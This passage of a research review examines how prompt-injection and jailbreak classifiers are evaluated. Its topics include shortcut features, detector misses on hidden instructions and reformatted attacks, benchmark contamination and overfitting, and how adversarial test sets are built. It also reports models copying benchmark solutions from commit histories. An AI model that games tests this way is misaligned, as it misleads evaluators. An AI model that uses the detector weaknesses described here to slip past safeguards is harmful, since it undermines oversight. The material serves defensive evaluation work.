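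Seven attempted remedies changed the overall result on omitted datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points:

- Training the probe against an opponent that tries to identify the dataset gained 0.4 points, but the effects on single datasets varied widely between runs.
- Three ways of reweighting the data, two by dataset size and one by attack category, cost between 0.5 and 1.0 points.
- Balancing the malicious and benign classes changed nothing.
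- Zeroing the 22 shortcut features in Gemma gained 0.7 points, the best result of the seven.
- Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset cost 1.75 points. Recall rose by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Deleting 16 random directions had no effect.

The last result suggests that some of the features that identify a dataset also identify attacks, so removing them makes attacks harder to detect. This is plausible, because email attacks are part of what distinguishes a dataset of email attacks from the others.

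Zenity has a commercial interest in showing that existing guardrails fall short, but the gap is more credible because it reflects badly on Fomin's own probe. The paper's comparisons with other guardrails deserve more caution, since the probe had been trained on 16 of the collections in the test and the rival products hadn't been fitted to them.

### A fix that worked on one style of prompt

The best evidence that a guardrail fits the style of its test comes from benign prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained detectors for prompt injection and tested them on harmless prompts that mention security, system prompts or instructions. They wrote 600 of these prompts and took 872 from public collections of chats and instructions. Two annotators checked a sample of 200 and disagreed about one, so bad labels can't explain much of the results that follow.

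The strongest detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa language model, had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are. The detector wrongly blocked 1.2% of ordinary benign prompts, but 48.1% of the written security prompts and 31.4% of the public ones.

Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless security prompts to the training data, written in the same style as their own test prompts but sharing no text with any test set. The false positive rate on their own test prompts fell from 48.1% to 0.1%. On the public prompts it went from 31.4% to 31.0%, which is within the noise. A smaller model, DistilBERT, showed nearly the same pattern, falling from 48.4% to 1.2% on their own test prompts and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the public ones. Varying the number of added prompts from 100 to 419 made no consistent difference to the rate on the public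 prompts.

A team that tested only on the written prompts would have concluded that it had solved the problem. The score was misleading because the extra examples resembled the test more than they resembled what real users write, not because test cases had leaked into training or anyone had tuned repeatedly against the score. Examples drawn from public chats might have helped more, but Shire and Kim didn't try that.

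Raising the threshold doesn't fix the detector's false positives. In one training run, 32.1% of the harmless security prompts scored 0.9 or higher. Even with the best threshold in hindsight that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, the detector wrongly blocked an average of 22.6% of the public prompts.

The benchmark also tests changes of subject separately from changes of format. The subject tests contain benign prompts and attacks in medicine, law, finance and computer code. DistilBERT caught 43.5% of the attacks in the code set and at least 99% in each of the other three. It also blocked about a quarter of the benign legal prompts, though that rate varied greatly between training runs. A single average score would have concealed both the missed attacks in code and the blocked legal prompts.

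Shire and Kim tested a change of format by taking harmless security prompts and wrapping them as data from a tool, padding them with other text, or putting an official-sounding line in front. The DeBERTa detector's false positive rate was 38.3% on the full set of harmless security prompts and 81.1% on the reformatted ones. Most of that rise is probably due to format, since the requests were meant to stay the same. The rate was highest, at 91.8%, for prompts with the official-sounding line, but that change is also the most likely to alter what a prompt means.

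The difficulty of a test set also depends on the model being tested. ProtectAI's detector wrongly flagged 41.0% of the written prompts and 8.3% of the public ones, while the small version of Llama Guard wrongly flagged 9.7% and 23.7%. Which product looks much better therefore depends on the set a developer chooses.

### When the threshold stops working

A classifier with a fixed threshold can fail when the cases change, even if it still ranks attacks above benign text. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the thresholds of three released detectors so that each flagged 1% of the benign prompts in one public dataset, then kept those thresholds for every other test. Biswas did the same with Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model that answered whether a text contained an injection. The table gives miss rates, with the AUC for the last kind of attack.

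| Detector | Direct injections, same dataset | Jailbreaks | Harmful text placed in documents | Instructions hidden in documents | AUC, hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 54.8% | 13.6% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 0.42 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 53.2% | 1.0% | 21.7% | 69.3% | 0.63 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 83.7% | 8.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a judge | 31.2% | 8.1% | 46.7% | 80.5% | 0.91 |

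All three released detectors missed more than half of the attacks before any shift in the test data. They did far better on jailbreaks, which came from a different dataset, so new data doesn't always lower a score. Biswas attributes the better results to jailbreaks being close to what these detectors were built to catch.

The last two columns show two different failures. ProtectAI's detector ranked hidden instructions slightly below harmless documents on average, so no threshold could have made it useful on these cases. The general model ranked them well, with an AUC of 0.91, but missed 80.5% of them because nearly all of its scores fell below the threshold. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, against a target of 1%, so the threshold could have been lower.

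Some false positive rates also rose. At thresholds meant to flag 1% of benign prompts, ProtectAI's detector flagged 39.7% of harmless documents, and the larger Prompt-Guard flagged 16.6% of the benign prompts in the jailbreak dataset.

Biswas most emphasizes another finding, that the detectors have almost complete confidence in their answers when they miss an attack. This confidence is measured as one minus the score, averaged over all missed attacks, and it stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test of the released detectors. The values are high mostly because the thresholds were low, at 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021. A missed attack scores below the threshold by definition, so the measure couldn't have been lower than about 0.97 for any of the detectors.

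Calibration error measures how far a model's scores are from the true frequencies, and it doesn't depend on the threshold. The larger Prompt-Guard had a calibration error of only 0.062 on harmful text in documents, even though its scores for the attacks averaged about 0.09 when they should have been near 1. The error was low because only 60 of the 838 documents were attacks. Even if every attack had scored zero, that would have added at most 60/838, or about 0.07, to the error. A low calibration error on mostly benign data is therefore weak evidence that a model misses few attacks.

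Biswas also checked whether the missed attacks were just weak, an objection that could apply to any test with invented attacks. About two in five of the attacks in documents worked against two undefended language models. Those the detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught.

### What one global threshold and duplicate checks can show

Some published evaluations avoid the threshold problem by choosing a new threshold for each benchmark, which an operator facing mixed traffic can't do. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, instead choose the single threshold that gives the highest F1 with at most 1% false positives, and apply it to all 16 public benchmarks in their test. They were testing their own company's detector, so their method is more useful to outsiders than their scores.

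They also check for near-duplicates. They split every prompt into overlapping five-character pieces and group any two prompts that share about 80% or more of their distinct pieces. A second round of cross-validation keeps each group together, so the detector isn't tested on near-copies of prompts it trained on. The difference between the two rounds estimates how much near-copies inflate the score. The check misses heavy paraphrases and translations, and it can't detect a cue that a whole dataset shares. The headline result still comes from ordinary cross-validation, the kind of test in which Fomin's probe reached 0.996.

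Goehausen and Sousa also run a leave-one-dataset-out test. They single out one role-play benchmark, on which the detector scored well below the average when it hadn't trained on that benchmark.

Their F1 scores of 98.5% to 98.7% in the five folds also need to be compared with a baseline. Attacks make up roughly 73% of the data, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 84.4%.

The best threshold varied from 0.20 to 0.65 across those folds, which suggests that familiar data hardly constrain it, although Goehausen and Sousa describe the values as tightly clustered. Shire and Kim found an even wider range, with chosen thresholds from 0.01 to 0.904 over five training runs and almost no change in F1. When few familiar cases score in the middle of the range, almost any threshold works on them. The choice can matter more on unfamiliar cases. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the best threshold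 for an omitted dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

### Do general models hold up better than specialised guardrails?

The evidence is mixed on whether a general language model acting as a judge copes better with new cases than specialised guardrails, as it might if those guardrails fail because they learned from narrow data. In Fomin's comparison, LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of direct harmful requests, its specialty, but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B, a general model of the same size, caught 85.8% and 60.0%. However, Llama-3.1-8B caught only 7.1% of instructions hidden in outside material, compared with 27.4% for LlamaGuard, and had slightly more false positives.

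The judge's results also depended on how Fomin worded its instructions, so choosing the wording is a form of tuning. Across four wordings, the judge's recall on hidden instructions ranged from 11% to 93%. With the wording that reached 93%, it flagged 18.9% of benign prompts overall and 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

In Biswas's test, the judge caught more direct injections than any of the specialised detectors and ranked hidden instructions far better. But when attacks included text addressed to the detector itself, the judge's miss rate rose from 70.8% to 80.9%, while the two specialised detectors in that test caught many more attacks, presumably because such text looks like an injection. Both judges were small open models from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how today's largest models would do.

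### Which of these drops are overfitting?

Shire and Kim's false positives are the clearest case of overfitting, if the term includes fitting the style of a test. Only the extra training examples changed, and the improvement did not extend beyond the style of those examples. None of these studies measured adaptive overfitting.

Distribution shift best explains the lower scores on reformatted prompts in PIDS-Bench and the general model's misses at a fixed threshold. The PIDS-Bench prompts kept the wording of each request and changed only its format. The general model was not trained on Biswas's dataset, so it could not have overfit to it in training, although the threshold came from that dataset.

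The gap Fomin reports is some combination of shortcuts and distribution shift. Testing on fresh prompts from familiar datasets rules out memorising, but the failed remedies suggest that the other two causes may not be fully separable in this data. This may not matter much for a release decision, since either cause means a score from familiar sources overstates performance on a new source.

Qwen3Guard's 57-point fall can't be attributed to any single cause. If the cause is contamination, the model's lead on public benchmarks is meaningless to a buyer comparing published scores. If the cause is subtle framing, the lead is real for blunt requests, and the model needs better training on disguised ones. Distinguishing between these explanations would require searching the training data for the public prompts or testing the model on new prompts that are as blunt as the public ones.

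## How quickly do tuned systems overfit to a public benchmark?

The guardrail studies above tested each model at a single date, so they can show how large a gap is but not how fast it developed. Developers need to know the speed to decide when to replace a test set. The best-documented cases come from coding agents, game-playing agents and chatbots, where scores have risen very fast, but it's much harder to show that overfitting caused the rise.

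### Fast progress and fast overfitting

The speed of overfitting can be measured in calendar time, which is the easiest to look up but doesn't show how much effort developers put in. It can also be measured by the number of submissions, meaning how many scores developers have received, or by the number of tuning rounds, in which they look at results, change the system and test it again.

These measures can give very different impressions of the same benchmark. ARC-AGI-1 tests abstract reasoning with grid puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, the organisers had kept the same 100 private tasks since 2019 and had reported about 10,000 scores on them. Five years is a long time to use one benchmark, but 10,000 scores is a lot for 100 tasks. Even the more favourable bound from earlier, which assumes that nobody used one score to design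 the next entry, allows an error of about 25 percentage points. The organisers planned to use one hidden set for interim scores and a larger one for final scores.

A fast rise in a public score isn't overfitting if the score on unseen cases rises with it. Let *P* be a system's score on the public set and *H* its score on a hidden set of the same kind. Between an old version 1 and a new version 2, the gap widens by

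$$\Delta = (P_2 - H_2) - (P_1 - H_1)$$

Δ is the gain in the public score minus the gain in the hidden score. If the public score rises by 20 points and the hidden score by 5, Δ is 15. If both rise by 20, Δ is zero, however quickly they rose. The hidden set can be somewhat harder than the public one, because subtracting the gains cancels out a constant difference in difficulty.

In practice the difference is rarely constant. The gap between two sets can change simply because systems improve, since nearly all systems fail at first on a very hard set and pass on a very easy one. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, for example, the gap narrowed as models improved. Comparing odds (cases solved divided by cases not solved) instead of percentages reduces this problem.

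### SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024, OpenAI launched a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. A coding agent receives a description of a problem and has to change the code to solve it, and hidden tests check whether the change works. Eighteen months later, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers stop too.

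OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16.4% of the benchmark. In one case the tests required a specific function name that the problem description didn't mention. A system that solved every problem except the flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so there may have been few fair problems left to solve.

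OpenAI also tested for contamination by having GPT-5 prompt three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the task for at least some problems. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have revealed them in its prompts, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those 31 are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole six-month rise. Memorisation may not explain the rise, though, because earlier models may have solved many of the same problems, and an agent can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from a project's conventions. OpenAI's claim that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure during training is plausible, but the company had no matched set of unseen problems on which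 to compare old and new models. Its evidence is reason enough to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show how fast they became inflated.

### SWE-Bench Pro: 57 points in eight months

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI, as the replacement. It withdrew the recommendation that July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and its human reviewers found 249 (34.1%). A separate audit of the whole set, reported in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

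Most of these faults can't explain the rise, because they make tasks harder to pass, but they do limit how high a system could honestly score. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but by the pipeline's count only 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 passes came from broken tasks. About 30 of the broken tasks had tests that were too lenient, which could account for some of those passes. At least 26 passes were therefore on tasks that were broken in other ways, such as having tests that checked for details the task didn't state. The human reviewers' counts imply at least 36 such passes.

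Some of those passes may be good guesses. Others may come from memory, although OpenAI had found contamination in SWE-Bench Pro to be rarer and milder than in Verified. Models may also have copied some answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A hidden set wouldn't expose this if its tasks also came with commit histories containing the solutions, since models could copy those too.

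Part of the rise probably comes from how people ran the test. GPT-5 scored about 23% at launch, but the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* now lists it at 41.78% in its high setting. Some of Scale's runs capped the cost and stopped the agent after 50 turns, while others allow 250 turns with no cost cap. The same model thus gained more than 18 points, about a third of the 57-point rise. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tests every model on the same setup in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Even one evaluator's results can shift when its software changes. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its own test setup in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

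SWE-Bench Pro has a private set of 276 tasks from the code of 18 startups. Scale published scores on this set at launch. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*, a vendor's page that relays Scale's results, gives later public and private scores for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The last column of the table shows the odds of solving a public task divided by the odds of solving a private one.

| Model | Public set | Private set | Gap (points) | Ratio of odds |
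|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, at launch | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 | 1.36 |
| GPT-5, at launch | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 | 1.72 |
| Muse Spark 1.1, later | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 | 1.50 |

The gap in points is wider for the newest model, but its odds ratio falls between those of the two older models. With only 276 private tasks, each gap has a standard error of roughly 3 points. The best private score in the table nearly tripled, from 17.8% to 51.5%. These figures therefore show little sign of growing overfitting, and considerable evidence that agents got better at code they had probably never seen.

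That conclusion is limited to three models, and the test setup changed between the first two and the third. It also doesn't cover whichever system reached 80.3%. The private code comes from different kinds of projects than the public code, so even the launch gaps could be due to differences in difficulty instead of contamination.

### ARC-AGI-3: agents tuned on three games

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of short games with no instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal, and scores higher for using fewer moves. The benchmark has 25 public games and 110 private ones.

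Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses, which are software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The researchers had access to only three of the public games at the time. A team at Duke University built one harness that let the model write Python code to search through its past moves. With this harness, the model solved all three games in about as many moves as people need. The foundation then ran the harnesses on the rest of the public games, which the researchers hadn't seen.

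On a variant of one unseen game, TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% alone and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another, BP35, it scored 0.0% both ways. The tuning therefore carried over to one unseen game, although the foundation concludes that a harness's performance on games its builders have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones. Two examples are too few to show how often it does. The harness seems to have solved a problem common to some games, perhaps keeping track of a long history, without helping on games that were difficult for other reasons.

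The foundation also released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves, with no tuning rounds. At the March 2026 launch, the best frontier model scored 0.50% on the private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. The replay program shows that a system can get a perfect public score without any skill, but the difference between its score and the frontier model's doesn't measure any system's overfitting.

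By July 2026, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) had reported nearly perfect results on the 25 public games. The study hid the benchmark's name and the games' real identifiers from the agents, but two of the models were released after the games became public and might still have recognised them. The paper claims saturation of the public set only and describes performance on the private sets as unknown. Testing the same agents on the private games wouldn't fully show whether they had overfit, because the foundation made those games harder and deliberately different in kind, so a drop could be due to distribution shift.

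*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) argues that developers can overfit to a private test set without seeing any of it if its tasks are too similar to the public ones. A developer can generate millions of puzzles in the same style, train on correct solutions, and cover the private tasks almost as densely as the public ones. Both scores then rise together, so Δ stays near zero and the matched hidden set doesn't reveal the overfitting. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects this has happened with its earlier puzzles, by accident or design. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given only grids of numbers, correctly named the colours that ARC puzzles assign to those numbers. This shows that the model had been exposed to ARC data, but not how much of its score depended on that exposure.

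### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by having people ask a question and vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that large companies overfit to it by testing many versions privately and publishing only the best score, even though the changing questions should make overfitting hard. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

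The main dispute is over how much this inflates a score. The paper gives two estimates from its simulation, about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 from testing 20. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result depends entirely on a variance the researchers had picked. LMArena's own analysis puts the gain at about 11 points after testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical critique of the simulation, also puts the effect at a tenth of the claimed size.

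The 11-point figure is about what luck alone would produce. The best of 50 equally good variants should score about 2.25 standard errors above the average, and 3,000 votes give a standard error of roughly 5 or 6 points. With fewer votes, the effect is larger. Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of about 20 points either way. LMArena is right that this difference is within the noise, but four other models ranked between the two scores, so a company that published only the higher one would have gained several places without improving its model. If those are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high.

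Real variants aren't identical, so a gap between their scores can reflect more than chance. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, a difference of about two standard errors, so voters probably did prefer one. LMArena says a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. The software developer Simon Willison thinks that quietly withdrawing the other scores encourages companies to game the leaderboard, and he was disappointed that LMArena's first response didn't address the practice.

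LMArena also says the bias fades as new people vote, which is true of the part that comes from luck. If a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena planned to label its score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes came in. If the Arena pools old and new votes, a score that began with 3,000 votes would still have about three-fifths of its original boost from luck after those 2,000. Counting only the fresh votes would remove that boost entirely. If a model scores well because it fits the tastes of Arena voters better than those of other users, new votes can't correct its score, because the new voters have the same tastes.

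Singh and colleagues tested for overfitting to Arena by training one small model on three mixtures of data. With no Arena data, the model beat a rival on 23.5% of the prompts in ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena questions. Its win rate rose to 42.7% with 30% Arena data and 49.9% with 70%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, was 66.5% with no Arena data, 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%. A single training run with no tuning was therefore enough to raise the ArenaHard win rate by 26 points without improving the MMLU score.

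LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge, so the gain may not show up in human votes. MMLU is also a poor comparison, because practice on chat questions wouldn't be expected to improve multiple-choice scores much. Chat questions from people who don't use the Arena would have been a better test of whether the model had overfitted or become a better chatbot. Even the Arena's live questions aren't all new, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

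### How far this applies to safety classifiers

None of these cases involves a safety classifier, and their timescales probably don't carry over to one. The eight months on SWE-Bench Pro reflect how much general models improved and how many companies were competing. A guardrail is often a small model that a team can retrain quickly, which allows many more rounds of tuning in the same period.

A classifier can overfit after a single round of training. One round of extra training was enough for Shire and Kim's strongest detector to fit the style of their own test prompts, and it hardly improved on the public ones. The single round of fixes to Anthropic's auto mode classifier also helped on hidden attacks, but Apollo Research supplied both those attacks and the ones Anthropic trained against. This makes the hidden attacks more like Shire and Kim's own test prompts than the public ones, so the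 result doesn't show how well the fixes would work on attacks from another source.

Contamination is likely to be harder to detect in a classifier than in a coding agent. OpenAI could prompt models to reproduce a fix to check for contamination, but a probe outputs only a score, so a developer would have to search the training data for test prompts instead. Test cases are also easier for a classifier to memorise, because each answer is a single label rather than a page of code.

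An implausibly high score can reveal overfitting to a benchmark without a hidden test set. If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a classifier that judges every case correctly will score 95%. One that scores 99% has learned some of the errors, either from the test cases themselves or from training data that the same people labelled.

The ARC experience suggests that developers should choose the hidden set carefully. Training on generated variations of known attacks is a sensible way to improve a guardrail, but if the hidden cases come from the same generator, the public and hidden scores will rise together even if the classifier learns nothing about other attacks. Similarly, Fomin's probe scored nearly perfectly on unseen prompts from familiar datasets but did worse on new datasets. A developer therefore needs some hidden cases from the same source as the public ones, to catch memorising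 and lucky selection, and others from a source that the training data doesn't cover.

Measuring the speed of overfitting directly would be fairly easy for open guardrails if a matched hidden set were available, because old versions often remain available to download. Someone could run each version of a model family on the public benchmark and the hidden set, and calculate Δ from one version to the next. But a matched hidden set is hard to get years after the public one came out. Publishers of new benchmarks can avoid this problem by withholding a random part at release.

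## How is an adversarial test set built, and can a fixed one stand in for an attacker who adapts?

Withheld benchmark cases are unfamiliar to a classifier, but they may still be easy to classify. An adversarial test set should contain cases that are likely to get past the classifier, so its builders have to decide what counts as harmful, which attacks to include, and which of those the developers may see. A well-built set allows a fair comparison of classifiers on known attacks. It can't stand in for an attacker who sees what the finished classifier blocks and tries something else, so a release decision also needs testing with live attacks.

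### Deciding what the classifier must block

Labeling a test case requires knowing what the classifier is for. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation of the Anthropic classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues later improved. Sharma and colleagues started from a written policy, called a constitution, with categories of harmful and harmless content. In the policy for chemical weapons, acquiring restricted chemicals is harmful and explaining high-school chemistry is harmless.

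The harmless list also includes dangerous requests unrelated to chemical weapons, such as creating a phishing scam, which a chemical-weapons classifier should let through. If a tester took harmful prompts from a general collection, the classifier would appear to miss many attacks that its policy doesn't cover, as ProtectAI's injection detector did with directly harmful requests.

Other policies are based on the law or on a particular product. Scale AI's *Fortress* page describes FORTRESS, a benchmark of requests that threaten national security or public safety, with categories taken from U.S. and international law. Anthropic has published a list of which cyber harms the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model are meant to block and which they are not. An outsider can use a list like this to check whether a request the classifiers let through was one they were meant to block.

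### A grid of harms and attack families

Builders next make a grid, with kinds of harm as rows and attack families as columns. An attack family is a group of techniques that share an idea, such as role-play, translation, or spreading a request over several messages. The builders then fill each cell with test cases.

The grid is most informative if the same requests appear with and without the attack. For version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, ran a standard set of harmful prompts with and without publicly known attacks. It reported the difference in results as a "resilience gap" for each kind of harm. If a system fails on 5% of the plain requests and 25% of the same requests with the attack applied, the gap is 20 percentage points, and the attack is the only thing that changed. Young's test of ten guardrails had no such pairs.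 The latest edition, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), breaks its results down by attack category as well as by hazard.

An overall miss rate can hide a serious weakness in one cell of the test grid. Suppose the grid crosses ten harms with eight attack families and has 25 cases in each of its 80 cells. A classifier that misses every case in one cell and catches everything else has a miss rate of 1.25%. That would satisfy most release criteria, even though an attacker who found that cell would get through every time.

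### Where the attacks come from

Builders can pay people to write attacks, generate them with a program, or collect them from past incidents. Each source leaves something out.

People can invent attacks that no program would produce, but they are expensive and tend to tailor their attacks to the model they are testing. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) used experienced red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They developed their prompts against a balanced mix of leading models, so that no single model would face a disproportionate number of prompts written to defeat it.

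A program can produce far more attacks, but mostly by recombining what people already know. Sharma and colleagues broke attacks into building blocks called primitives and combined them. The primitives came from published research, Anthropic's own attacks on prototypes, and text transformations such as translation and ciphers.

Past incidents are the most realistic source of test cases. Anthropic, for example, tested its auto mode classifier on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. But an incident reaches the test set only if somebody noticed it, so the attacks that worked best may be missing.

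Attacks from any of these sources may also be duds. Heavy rewording can destroy the request, and a program can't detect that the result no longer asks for anything harmful. A careless tester then counts the main model's useless answer to a dud as a successful defence. Sharma and colleagues therefore discarded attempts that failed to get a harmful answer from a "helpful-only" model, a version without safety training. They also checked that the answer to a reworded request overlapped enough with the answer to the original.

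### Keeping attacks away from the developers

Builders can withhold whole attack families rather than split attacks at random, because a random split puts the same techniques in both halves. Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 attempts built from primitives and transformations that they had not used to vary the classifiers' training data. Some were entirely new jailbreaks, and others were designed to get past a system with classifiers. The system refused more than 95% of these attempts with classifiers, while the same model without them refused 14%.

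Withholding a family is harder when attacks are combinations. Suppose a program joins 50 primitives in pairs, which makes 1,225 pairs. If the builders withhold ten primitives, 780 pairs contain only familiar ones, 45 contain only withheld ones, and 400 mix the two. The mixed pairs can't go into training without revealing the withheld primitives. They can go into the test, but they need a separate miss rate, because a classifier may catch them by recognising the familiar primitive.

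The 95% figure has two weaknesses as a holdout result. First, Sharma and colleagues chose the system's two operating thresholds to catch the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false positives, and that dataset included the withheld attacks. With only two thresholds to choose, this probably raised the score only a little. Second, the withheld attacks weren't equally new to the system's two classifiers, one for requests and one for replies. The reply classifier did better on the withheld attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a new way of asking doesn't necessarily produce a new kind of answer, and that some of these attacks made the main model's replies stranger and easier to flag.

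Cunningham and colleagues split their data by person, testing classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never gone into training. This keeps any one person's habits and techniques from appearing in both training and test data, although two people can still have the same idea. They then weakened the split by using the test set to choose the weights for combining two classifiers. Equal weights did nearly as well for their main combination, so the choice can't have helped it much.

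Splitting attacks by date resembles a real release more closely than splitting them at random. The developers train on attacks found by a certain date, and the testers use only later ones. A random split would let the classifier learn from attacks that didn't exist when it would have shipped. Later attacks may also be harder. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies describes attackers becoming more sophisticated as defences improve.

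Near-duplicates can undermine any of these splits. If a program produces 1,000 versions of one attack and the builders put a random 80% in training, each of the 200 test versions will have 800 near-duplicates in the training set. Builders should group the versions before splitting and keep each group entirely in training or entirely in test. Goehausen and Sousa relied on text overlap for this, but builders who generated the versions themselves can instead record which request and technique each one came from. Grouping also gives a more accurate count of tests, since 200 versions of one attack are much closer to one test than to 200.

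### Checking the labels

The people who label the cases should not be the ones who wrote them, and they should not know what the classifier decided. At least two of them should label the same sample, so that the builders can measure how often they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when nearly all the cases are harmful. Two people who each call 95% of cases harmful, at random, will agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this. With *p_o* for the observed agreement and *p_e* for the agreement expected by chance:

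$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If the two labellers agree on 95% of cases, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A release criterion that allows at most 2% misses makes little sense if the labellers disagree on 5% of cases.

To make replies easier to judge, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each harmful prompt in FORTRESS, asking whether a reply gives specific pieces of dangerous help. Three language models answer each question, and the majority answer is used. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a Korean adaptation of the benchmark, also has separate questions for every prompt. Its builders had to replace places and institutions in the questions as well as in the prompts, because a question that was only translated could check for the wrong answer.

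### Benign twins

The benign half of a test set needs as much care as the harmful half. FORTRESS pairs each of its 1,010 adversarial prompts, 500 of which are public, with a benign prompt on a similar topic. If the adversarial prompt asks for a plan to repeat a crime, the benign one might ask for a historical account of it. A system that reacts only to the topic will block both.

The benchmark tests whole models with their safeguards, but the same pairs could test a classifier. Each reply is scored by the percentage of yes-or-no questions that most of the judges answer yes, so a reply that gives two out of five dangerous details scores 40. The model's risk score is the average across replies, and its over-refusal score is the percentage of twins it refuses. In Scale AI's online table, two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, share first place with risk scores of 12.96 and 16.01,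 a difference within the margins of error. But Claude refused 21.07% of the twins, compared with 7.42% for o3. DeepSeek R1 refused only 0.49% and had a risk score of 74.39.

Scale AI keeps the other half of the prompts private to prevent contamination, so developers who test their own models have only the public half. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a test of a model built for agents. Its safety score (100 minus the risk score) was 67.0 with the system message that the service adds automatically, compared with 58.4 for the base model. It also answered 96.4% of the benign prompts. The developers used a different judge from Scale AI's, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those on the leaderboard. Developers can overfit to the 500 public prompts by rewriting the system message until the model does well on them.

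Twins are fairly easy benign cases because their writers made the innocent purpose clear. Most of the models in Scale AI's table refuse fewer than 6% of them. Requests from real users are often less clear, which may be why *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) uses FORTRESS for harmful prompts but takes its benign prompts from five other collections. Several of those collections contain harmless questions that look dangerous.

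### Harmless text with trigger words

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, suspected that prompt injection detectors were reacting to single words, such as "ignore", that are common in attacks but also appear in ordinary sentences. To test this, they built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless texts full of such words.

They found the words by ranking every word by frequency in a collection of attacks and again in a collection of ordinary requests. For each word *w* they calculated

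$$\Delta r(w) = R_b(w) - R_m(w)$$

where *R_b* is its rank in the benign collection and *R_m* its rank in the malicious one. A word that ranks 50th in attacks and 4,000th in ordinary requests has a difference of 3,950, which makes it a likely trigger. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed words that had nothing to do with attacks, which left 113. GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 harmless sentences with one trigger word each, 113 with two and 113 with three. Another pass by the model and a manual review checked that the sentences were safe.

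The four open detectors tested all scored below 60% accuracy, so each wrongly blocked more than 40% of the sentences. Li and Liu compare this with 50% for random guessing, but that baseline isn't very meaningful because the set has no harmful cases, and a detector that never blocked anything would score 100%. Llama Guard 3 and the commercial detector Lakera Guard did well on NotInject but were weak at catching real attacks.

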